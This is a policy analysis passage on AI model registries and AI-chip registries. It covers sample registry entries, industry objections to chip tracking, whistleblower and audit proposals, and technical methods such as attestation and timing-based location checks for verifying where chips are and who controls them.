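McKernon and colleagues list three risks of their proposed registry. It could leak sensitive information, excessive reporting could slow developers and overwhelm the agency, and developers could ignore the registry or file inaccurate entries if they faced no penalty. They suggest confidentiality to address the first risk, and fines and customer checks to address the third.

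They address the second mainly by asking less of developers. Developers would report only the tests they had already done, and countries could recognise one another's registrations. The drawback is that a careful developer with many worrying test results would have more to report than a careless one with none.

The form is hard to keep short, as the questions about training data show. The summary of the 2024 proposal includes the data's origin, but the detailed recommendations postpone questions about sources and copyright because AI companies would resist them. Until then, developers would only tick categories such as text, images or biological data. Hadfield's 2026 paper proposes including the sources, a significant addition for companies that fear copyright lawsuits.

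### A sample entry

The entry below follows the 2024 design. It describes a fictional model from Alder Labs, the company renting chips in the earlier sample record. An "outsider" here is someone without access to the developer's systems or staff.

| Field | Sample entry | Could an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Alder Labs, with its legal address and an emergency contact | Yes, in the company register |
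| Family and version | Alder 4, version 4.2; released 1 October 2026 | The name and date, yes |
| Openness | Weights, data and code all private; customers pay for access | Mostly |
| Parameters | 2.4 trillion in total, 600 billion active | No, because the weights are private |
| Amount of data | 30 trillion tokens | No |
| Types of data | Text and images; no biological data | Partly; tests can suggest what the data included, but can't rule much out |
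| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning | Only as a rough estimate |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers; accepts text and images | Only what the model accepts |
| Hardware | Clusters with a total peak speed of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second; runs on Northmere Cloud | Partly, if the cloud company cooperates |
| Security | How Alder Labs protects the weights, data and code | No |
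| Test results | Methods and scores, including attempts to defeat the safeguards | Partly, by repeating tests on the public version |
| Purpose | General assistant for writing and programming | Yes, broadly |
| Monitoring | Which problems the company watches for, and when it alerts the government | No |

The figures that most often decide whether a model must register are its parameter count, the amount of training data, measured in tokens, and its training compute. An outsider can't check any of them directly. McKernon and colleagues would require the reported parameter count and compute to be accurate within 10 per cent, and the token count within 5 per cent. They would judge reported compute against an independent assessment, but they leave audits to later rules.

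Officials could at least check that the figures agree. Six times 600 billion active parameters times 30 trillion tokens is 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves a plausible 1.2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. This check would catch careless mistakes. But if Alder Labs wanted to avoid registering, it could claim 25 trillion tokens and 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which also agree.

Including training dates, which the 2024 design leaves out, would make the lie harder. At 40 per cent utilisation, the clusters in the entry would take about 145 days to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If a chip registry and the cloud company's rental records confirmed the hardware and the dates, Alder Labs' lower figure would imply utilisation of about 32 per cent. That would be low enough to justify asking questions but would not prove that Alder Labs lied.

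## The case against registries, and the alternatives its critics prefer

The most organised opposition to chip registries comes from chipmakers, who mainly object to how a government would check the entries. In March 2026 their American trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require a way to establish where exported AI chips are. The *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips.

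*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the engineering problems. A chip can't connect to the internet by itself, and some data centres deliberately have no outside connection. Large cloud companies also leave some of their chips switched off. These are good reasons not to treat a missing signal from a chip as proof of smuggling.

The objections about cost and timing are weaker. CSIS notes that a new chip design takes two to three years, while the bill originally allowed six months. But CSIS also describes a way to check location with a firmware update costing less than $1 million and a network of servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. By November 2026 the bill accepted inspections or company attestations in place of signals from the chip. A registry of sales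 and holdings could start without any new technology.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia privately agrees the tracking is possible. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This rests on Foster's word, because he said the representatives never put anything in writing, and Nvidia, which belongs to the trade association, did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available.

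Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. That makes it hard to keep calling tracking untested for customers who cooperate. But the software runs on the customer's own servers, so its wide use doesn't show that it would work against a customer who tampered with it.

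Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any law required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also objects to this standard of proof, because nobody can test the technology at that scale without first deploying it.

### Losing customers

The industry also fears that buyers will turn to suppliers who don't track their chips. In 1998, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and selling them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the rules. A congressman who voted for the change recalls this history in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and warns that the Chip Security Act and two related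 bills could have the same effect on AI chips. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite case is a precedent for manufacturers redesigning products to avoid American parts, but those export rules were much more burdensome than a requirement to record a chip's location. The Huawei figures are less relevant because they cover sales inside China, where the US government bars Nvidia from selling its best chips. That ban is a more likely explanation for the figures than dislike of tracking.

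DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but says that a government mandate would make American technology look as if Washington controlled it. On this view, a mandate could do damage even if the same software is harmless when companies choose to use it. CSIS compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s scheme backed by the US National Security Agency to give the government access to encryption keys in consumer devices. European and Asian companies won business by offering alternatives. China has already accused Nvidia of building "backdoors" into one of its chips.

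According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, however, six companies told congressional leaders in June 2026 that they expected tracking to bring faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. Both sides are making predictions about future sales. Nvidia's new requirement should provide some evidence, because overseas cloud companies that dislike it can look for another supplier.

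### Registering companies instead of models

The main scholarly objection to model registries is that a model is a poor unit of regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, as it often does with banks and insurers. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

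Ball and Ramakrishnan first criticize thresholds based on training compute. These thresholds ignore the computation that a model uses after training to produce its answers, which can contribute as much to its abilities as training does. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more time to work on a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that could outperform many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

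Training compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on a successful training run and another 2 × 10^25 on failed work that it has to discard. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the failed work counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about the computation used to generate artificial training data, and about models that might keep learning after release. Each question has several reasonable answers, and American states could choose different ones.

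A rule could instead cover models proven to have a dangerous ability, but then developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities. McKernon and colleagues' condition for smaller models has this problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. Spies might steal an important algorithm from a company with poor security. A developer might also have one model that is good at acting independently but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if each had an accurate and reassuring entry in a registry.

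These are strong arguments against using training compute to decide who has to register, but much weaker ones against keeping a list of models. A law could use spending to decide which companies must register and then require each one to list its models, including small ones like o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combinations like this. They don't want company-based regulation to be the only kind, and they discuss a law in which one powerful model would bring all of a developer's risky activities under regulation. A hospital would still need the list of models to check which model it had bought.

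A spending threshold would also miss some developers, such as one that built a dangerous model for $200 million or one that cheaply fine-tuned a model someone else had released. Companies near the threshold would argue about which spending counts as AI research, much as they would argue about which computation counts as training.

### People who don't file, or file falsely

A law that registers either models or companies depends on forms that the regulated companies fill in. Sceptics can point to the chip trade, where Nvidia already requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to take part in inspections. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* describes a case in which US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro with illegally sending $510 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The smugglers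 allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. A registry that relied on the buyers' certificates and those inspections could have listed the missing servers as present.

Factory records can also be misleading. The foundry TSMC made chips for the company Sophgo, but they turned out to be Huawei's AI chips. According to a letter by Congressman John Moolenaar, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, Huawei obtained millions of controlled pieces of silicon this way in 2023 and 2024. A registry based on foundry reports could have counted every piece correctly and still listed Sophgo as the customer instead of Huawei.

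Critics usually object that cheats won't register. For chips, that is only part of the problem, because a false entry can hide more than a missing one. Missing entries are a bigger problem for models, because there is nothing like the foundries' production totals to check a model registry against.

In a March 2026 letter, the office of Sen. Cotton, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that the methods used in the smuggling cases showed the need for new ways to catch smugglers.

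### Paying whistleblowers

An employee may know which servers are dummies even when the inspector doesn't. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal chip exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Someone whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, so a $50 million fine would pay $5 million to $15 million. The bureau would have 60 days to open an investigation into a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Employers couldn't punish staff for lawful reports. The office of Rep. Kean, who introduced the House version, says foreign citizens could claim rewards too.

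The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it at the desk, where Congress Docket still listed it on 9 June. A House committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* named three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, but not this one. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

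Whistleblower rewards would work best against companies that the United States can fine. A shell company in Malaysia might disappear without paying, which would leave the whistleblower with nothing. American employment law would also offer little protection to a warehouse worker in Shanghai. Officials also could not assume that a company was honest just because nobody had reported it.

A registry would make tips more useful, because an investigator who received a photograph of a chip's serial number could look up who was supposed to have the chip. In 2025, CNAS called for both a notification duty and a whistleblower programme.

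### Customer checks by suppliers

Customer checks can cover people who rent chips, whom a registry of owners would miss. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. CSIS wants cloud companies to verify their customers as banks do. Nvidia has begun asking cloud companies to guarantee that restricted firms won't use their chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

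Suppliers lose money when they turn customers away. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave customer checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to approve the sale. US officials have reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's checks (Dent, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, 2026).

Each supplier also sees only its own customers. A developer that wanted to hide a large training project could rent chips from five cloud companies, and none of them would know the total. Officials could find the total by combining the five companies' records, but they would then be keeping a registry of renters.

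### Audits and penalties

In an audit, someone other than the owner inspects the chips. CSIS proposes hiring more investigators and posting officials to places where smugglers redirect shipments, such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Auditors wouldn't need to check every chip. If 5 per cent of the chips on a long list were missing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. If only one chip in 1,000 were missing, they would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance of finding one.

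Those figures assume that auditors can recognise a dummy and that their list is complete. A complete list requires either a registry or sales records good enough to serve as one, so audits are a poor substitute for a registry.

Tougher penalties could help whichever system a government chose. ChinaTalk's discussion argues that export controls need a "BNP Paribas moment", a reference to the French bank that agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking US sanctions. Better records would make violations easier to prove, but they would not deter smugglers if prosecutors rarely brought charges.

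### The questions in dispute

The two sides disagree about values, such as how far a government should reach into private business, but they also disagree about facts that someone could investigate:

- How many chips go astray? Nvidia has called the known diversion a drop in the ocean compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Random audits would give a better estimate than either, since the known cases are only the ones that somebody caught.
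- Can an owner defeat a location check? Critics expect smugglers to fake or delay the signals. Supporters point to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips, but a prototype has to survive deliberate attacks before it can answer the critics.
- How much does a chip's location reveal about its use? CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor.
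- Would customers give up American chips to avoid tracking, and could they find equally good ones elsewhere?
- Does training compute still pick out the models that governments most need to know about?
- If a developer didn't register a powerful model, how would officials find out?
- Would officials have the staff to act on what they learned? Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as extremely constrained, and a registry would give it more leads to follow.

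## Whether a registry can show where a chip is and who holds it

Much of the dispute over location checks is about whether anyone can confirm a registry entry without going to see the chip. Confirming an entry remotely takes evidence that a reply came from the chip in the entry and that the chip was near the stated address when it replied.

### Identifying a chip from a distance

The simplest identifier is a serial number. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the number into the chip, so an inspector can read it from the hardware and through software and check that the readings match. A serial number sent over a network proves very little, because any computer can send a number someone has typed in.

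A hardware key is much harder to imitate. It is a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages without revealing it. The registry's operator can use it to check a chip that nobody has seen since it left the factory:

1. During manufacture, the maker stores a secret key in the chip. The maker also signs a certificate linking the chip's ID to a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to make them.
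2. The registry's operator records the ID and the public key.
3. Later, a checker sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature, usually with a signed description of its firmware.
5. The checker confirms that the signature fits the public key and that the maker signed the certificate.

This procedure is called attestation. The random number prevents an owner from recording one good reply and reusing it. A correct reply shows that a device with the right key was switched on and connected when the checker asked. It can also show that the device is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates, as the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. The reply doesn't show where the chip is or who owns it.

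Attestation also relies on the manufacturer, which could in principle certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist. The US government might accept Nvidia's certificates without much worry, but China would have more reason to hesitate if they were used as evidence under a treaty.

### Measuring distance by delay

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Brass and Aarne compare ways of locating chips. They advise against satellite navigation because the signals may not reach chips inside a data centre and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. They also consider IP addresses and mobile phone masts too easy to manipulate, and prefer to measure how long the chip takes to reply to messages.

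A server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. (*Disjoint in Name Only* (2026), a study of internet cables, uses 204 km, which makes little difference here.) The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

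The chip is usually much closer than that, because some of the time goes on things other than travel in a straight line:

round-trip time = (2 × distance ÷ 200) + extra time

The extra time includes detours in the cables, queues in network equipment and the time the chip takes to sign. It can't be less than zero, because the chip can't sign a random number before receiving it. An owner can add delay, but that only raises the chip's maximum possible distance. To make the chip look nearer than it is, the owner would have to send the signal faster than light travels in fibre. A signal needs at least 30 milliseconds to travel over fibre to a chip 3,000 km from the landmark and back, so that chip can't pass a 10-millisecond test.

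Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre, at up to about 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. A checker could assume that speed, which no signal can exceed, but the radius of the 10-millisecond circle would then grow to 1,500 km. IAPS thinks more than half of the correctly declared chips it tried to clear might then fail, because ordinary connections are too slow to prove that the chips are close enough.

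Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every landmark's circle. Added delay makes the circles larger but leaves the chip inside all of them. Timing is much better at ruling out locations than at pinpointing one, because methods that use the delays to estimate a single most likely position are easier to mislead. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

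The method also assumes that the landmarks' operators are honest. In a study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. This is a reason to limit the number of landmarks in countries whose governments might interfere with them, even though landmarks near the chip give the best measurements.

### What the tests found

IAPS illustrated the method with published delays between ordinary servers and didn't test any AI chips. A signal from a Tokyo data centre to Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which means the two are at most 933 km apart. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a maximum of 4,848 km.

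The real distances are about 400 km and 1,370 km, so the method overestimated both by a wide margin. The Tokyo result still rules out a chip in Shanghai, because even a perfectly straight fibre from there would take almost 7 milliseconds. The 933 km circle includes part of North Korea, but IAPS considers such a fast connection from there extremely unlikely.

The Shanghai result proves much less, because a chip in Tokyo with a slow connection could produce the same delay. Officials could only say that they hadn't ruled out China. Routes can also be so indirect that the delay rules out nothing. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The formula turns 356 milliseconds into 35,600 km, which is farther than any place on Earth is from Seoul.

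Researchers have obtained better figures by measuring local conditions first. An unsigned paper with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and describes a practical version of this method. Landmarks would first time signals to one another over known distances. They would then time about 20 replies from the chip and use the fastest, since it has the least added delay. They would repeat the test over hours or days before flagging a chip.

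The unsigned paper cites a 2022 study by Kohls that achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study by Sheng that achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Half the estimates have errors larger than the median. These methods also depend on normal internet delays. In the version based on Sheng's work, about 5 per cent of the known pairs fall outside the curve that converts delay into maximum distance. An owner with a private fibre line might deliberately fall outside the curve by avoiding the queues and detours it assumes, but would still be subject to the simple 200 km limit.

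Using network delay to locate AI chips has been demonstrated at least once. Transformer reports that the demonstration used Nvidia H100s and landmarks on Google's cloud, but gives no figure for the error. Nvidia's optional tracking software also infers location from network delay, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of tracking as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

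Landmarks have to be closest together near borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a reply within about 1 millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad, and the signing alone could take much of that time. IAPS originally expected a few dozen landmarks to be enough worldwide, but Transformer reports that its later estimate is 100 to 500.

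A registry makes a chip's location easier to check because the checker starts with a stated address and only has to test whether the chip could be there. It also limits what a smuggler can do by adding delay, since a false entry would look plausible only if the registered address were within a few hundred kilometres of the chip's real location.

### Making allowance for slow replies

A landmark has to accept replies from correctly located chips even when the network is slow, and a smuggler can use each millisecond of that allowance to hide about 100 km of extra distance. Suppose replies from a chip in its registered data centre usually take between 9 and 15 milliseconds, so the landmark accepts anything up to 15. Moving the chip 600 km farther away would add at least 6 milliseconds to each reply, but the fastest replies could still pass.

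*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes a chip package with its own 5G radio to reduce the allowance. The radio would connect to a private cell at the data centre, run by a licensed phone company instead of the chip's owner. In simulation, reply times over ordinary 5G varied so much that the allowance was about 39 milliseconds. A faster and steadier type of 5G cut it to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 km, and the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G, replies had to be relayed from 2,000 km away before the system rejected them all.

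The simulation had one device in an otherwise idle cell, while a real cell might have to serve thousands of chips. It also assumed that nobody could tamper with the package. Even if a manufacturer built the design successfully, it wouldn't help with chips already in use without the radio.

The study is more immediately useful for handling false alarms. Its time limit would reject about one in 1,000 replies from compliant chips. If a registry checked a million compliant chips daily, about 1,000 would fail every day. Rajaraman and colleagues would therefore make a chip that failed pause until it passed, and flag it only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks. If failures were unrelated, a compliant chip would reach nine in about one in a million runs of 1,000 checks. A network fault that slowed replies for an hour could cause related failures, and would affect every chip in the building.

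A missing reply is even harder to interpret. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing checks offer little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when some of the smuggling happens. The unsigned paper proposes that owners report when a chip is going offline, for instance because they are reselling it, but the registry would then be relying on what owners declare instead of a measurement.

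### Keeping the key in the chip

A timing check measures the distance to whatever device holds the chip's signing key. If somebody copied the key into another device near the landmark, that device could answer correctly while the real chip was in another country. The unsigned paper also notes that most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor has to relay messages to and from them. That processor must never be able to make the signatures itself, or the server could keep passing the check after someone had removed its AI chips.

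*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that Nvidia's current protections weren't designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, which every owner has. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report from a 2024 workshop of hardware security and AI researchers, lists resistance to tampering, potentially by attackers as capable as governments, as an open challenge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expresses doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, and says that new chips could be needed.

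Keys are still useful even if they can be extracted. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler who extracts one has to repeat the work on the next chip, which would be a serious obstacle to moving thousands. A software flaw that exposed every key would be much worse. The registry's operator might notice a copied key if replies with the same ID came from two distant places within a few milliseconds, but not if the original chip stayed offline.

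Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a test for the manufacturing variations that Sastry and colleagues mention. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies between chips. The checker sends a number that changes the race, so an owner can't store one result and reuse it. They tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s with two such numbers and ten runs of each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better match from two runs identified it every time.

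Picking one chip out of 24 is far easier than picking it out of a million, although a registry would often need only to confirm a stated identity. Tee and Happel also say researchers still need to test whether the results remain stable as chips age, change temperature or travel. Speed is the biggest difficulty for location checks, because each run took about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could make the program run 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide about 2,900 km of distance. The fingerprint could still help an inspector who had the chip in front of them, because those milliseconds wouldn't matter.

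Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. He relies instead on later inspections, which could detect the damage that most such attacks leave, especially if the manufacturer used tamper-evident packaging. Remote checks would therefore need occasional in-person inspections as well.

### Checking a sample in person

An on-site inspection starts with a list of the chips that should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that US export records are a poor substitute for a registry because they show how many chips companies have shipped over time, not how many are now at a site. US rules require inventory logs only from certain approved data centres, which must also report twice a year.

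At the site, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the list, examine the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. They would also verify the identities of the people showing them around, since US prosecutors allege that one defendant in the Super Micro case posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors can use video instead of travelling, but an owner could stage the scene or fake the footage with AI. Another option is to ask the owner to send back a randomly chosen chip at short notice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates such requests as highly effective but untried in export control.

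The sample sizes given earlier for audits come from a short formula. Let *f* be the fraction of registered chips that have gone missing. A randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent choices are all present with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the chips in a registry are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of discovering that at least one is missing. A 99 per cent chance takes 459 checks. These numbers are almost the same for a registry of a million chips as for one of 100,000, but 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 chips. If only 1,000 chips were missing from a registry of ten million, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

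Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, particularly if owners sent them to a central site. At that rate, one inspector could do 300 checks in less than four months, and 30 inspectors could do 30,000 in a year, which a government could afford.

The formula can overstate the chance that a badly designed inspection will detect missing chips. If inspectors miss half of the dummies, the chance of detection from 300 checks falls from 95 per cent to about 78 per cent. The formula also assumes that each chip is chosen independently at random. Suppose 100 data centres hold equal numbers of chips and one of them has lost all its chips. Inspectors who check 100 chips at each of three random sites have only a 3 per cent chance of choosing the empty site. Spreading the same 300 checks over all the sites would improve their chances but require much more travel.

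A missing chip has not necessarily been smuggled. If careless records and unreported failures account for 2 per cent of entries, 300 checks would find about six missing chips on average without any smuggling. If another 1 per cent had been smuggled, the average would be nine. But inspectors could easily find nine by chance when the average was six, so they would struggle to tell whether any chips had been smuggled. A registry can therefore detect smuggling more reliably when honest owners keep accurate records.

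### Choosing when to inspect

An inspector can confirm only that chips were at a site at the time of the visit. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster described a Singapore data centre that passed an Nvidia inspection and was found empty a week or two later. A registry that recorded only the inspection could have shown those chips as verified for months afterwards.

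If inspectors always come in January and July, an owner can move chips out in February and know that nobody will check until July. Random visits remove that safe period. Suppose every site has a 1 per cent chance of a visit each day, regardless of when inspectors last came. Each site would get between three and four visits a year on average, and someone who removed chips would have a 26 per cent chance of an inspection within 30 days and a 60 per cent chance within 90.

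Short notice also matters, because an owner with two weeks to prepare can bring a batch of chips back from another country in time for the count. A few hours' notice would prevent most such returns, but it would be hard to arrange abroad, where inspectors may need visas and the host government's permission. Remote checks can help because they need no travel. A landmark could contact a random selection of chips every hour. If several at one site stopped replying, inspectors could visit before the owner had time to replace the chips.

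### Chips missing from the registry

Neither sampling nor timing can find a chip that was never registered. Even detailed verification plans often do not address this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to gather evidence of what chips are doing, excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

Factory output gives the registry's operator a total to compare with the entries:

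unaccounted for = chips produced − chips in service − chips in transit or storage − confirmed scrap

Suppose packagers finished 1,000,000 chips, and the registry shows 930,000 in service, 40,000 in transit or storage and 20,000 scrapped. That leaves 10,000 unaccounted for. Investigators couldn't tell from this comparison who has the missing chips, but they would know to look for them and roughly how large an undeclared data centre they might find.

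This works only if the production figure is accurate. Foundries count pieces of silicon, and that count can differ from the number of finished chips because some pieces fail during packaging and some products contain two large pieces instead of one. If a packager received silicon for 1,050,000 chips and overstated its losses by one percentage point, it could hide 10,500 finished chips, more than the gap in the example. The registry's operator should therefore count finished chips after testing, and inspectors should ask packagers to keep their rejects until someone has counted them.

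Comparing the number of chips produced with the number registered catches different kinds of cheating than inspecting a sample of registered chips. If a smuggler registers 10,000 chips to a shell company, the totals still match, but an inspector who visits the address may find it empty. If a packager sells 10,000 chips without registering them, random checks of the registry won't find them, but the totals will differ. Someone who controls both the production count and the registration can evade both tests, which is why Shavit wants independent monitoring of the factories.

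Older chips are harder to account for because many lack the security features that Shavit's plan needs, and manufacturers may be unable to add them. Past sales records could provide a rough total. If a registry invited owners to register a million older chips and they registered 95 per cent of them, 50,000 would still be missing, enough for five clusters of 10,000. The operator should keep separate totals for each chip type and production period, so that a large gap among older chips doesn't hide a small one among newer chips.

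Repairs can also introduce errors. If the registered ID belongs to a circuit board, a technician who moves the chip to a new board may create a second entry for it. If the manufacturer takes back a faulty chip and sends a replacement, the totals stay right only if both sides record the exchange. A single error matters little, but CNAS's failure estimates imply that a large registry would have to process tens of thousands of repairs and replacements a year.

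The comparison omits foreign production unless the foreign government takes part. A US registry might account for every Nvidia chip and still contain nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips that Huawei sells in China. This omission matters little if the registry's purpose is to catch smuggled American chips, but it matters a great deal under a treaty that limits a country's total computing power, because China's government could comply fully with the rules on imported chips while expanding its supply of domestic ones. Inspectors enforcing such a treaty would also need access to Chinese factories.

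### Owners, operators and users

Finding a chip at its registered address doesn't prove that its registered owner controls it. The table below uses the fictional companies from the earlier sample record and adds complications the record could miss.

| Question | Possible answer | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who legally owns the chip? | Northmere Cloud | Sales contract and payment records |
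| Who controls the owner? | An investor who bought most of Northmere's shares last month | Company filings, including foreign ones |
| Who runs the building? | A property company that rents space to Northmere | Lease and site inspection |
| Who can use the chip? | Alder Labs, which rents it over a network | Rental agreement and access records |
| Who decides what Alder does with it? | A foreign parent company | Ownership records and investigation |

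The chip's signed reply doesn't contain the answer to any of these questions. It would be the same before and after the investor bought Northmere, because the chip, the address and the legal owner wouldn't have changed. A registry that requires a report only when someone sells a chip would have no record of the takeover.

A signature is also weak evidence of possession. If Northmere secretly sold a chip and the buyer cooperated, Northmere's computers could forward the checker's messages to the chip and return its signed replies. A timing check would limit how far away the chip could be, but a chip in the next street would still pass. An inspector might find the chip in the wrong building, or in the right building with the buyer's equipment around it.

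Location checks can support export controls by showing that a chip isn't in a prohibited country, even if they don't show who controls it. They do much less to stop a prohibited company from renting chips located in a permitted country. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* excludes such rentals from its proposal.

Suppliers can look for hidden owners through know-your-customer checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends software that searches company filings for links to restricted businesses. According to the paper, these searches are useful before an export but unsuitable for continuous monitoring, since a buyer with a clean record can be sold to a new owner after delivery. It also warns that companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

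US law gives suppliers only a limited duty to find out what happens to chips after a sale. Nvidia and server makers aren't responsible for what later buyers do unless they know that a reseller intends to divert the chips. But they must investigate warning signs and can't deliberately avoid learning the facts. The rules also bind resellers abroad, but US officials may need a foreign government's help to see their records.

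A registry could require owners to report changes in their controlling shareholders and in who has the right to use large groups of chips. Officials could compare those reports with company filings, contracts and bank payments, and question the staff who run the machines. These checks could still miss a controller who gives orders privately through a loyal director, because the paperwork may all be genuine and the chip may be in its registered location.

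## Whether a registry can show what chips are used for

An inspector could find all of Northmere Cloud's chips at the registered address and still not know who was using them, because the company rents them out and a registry of owners doesn't list renters.

Chinese companies have used chips they don't own by renting capacity in data centres abroad. US rules stopped them from buying the most advanced chips but did not stop them from renting, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips, and the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links their demand to data centres that served China. A registry of owners could have listed all those chips correctly under the names of local companies.

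To show what chips are used for, a registry would need to record who rents them and what the renters compute. Governments have made more progress on recording who the renters are, because a supplier can ask who its customers are without examining their work.

### The US rule on remote access

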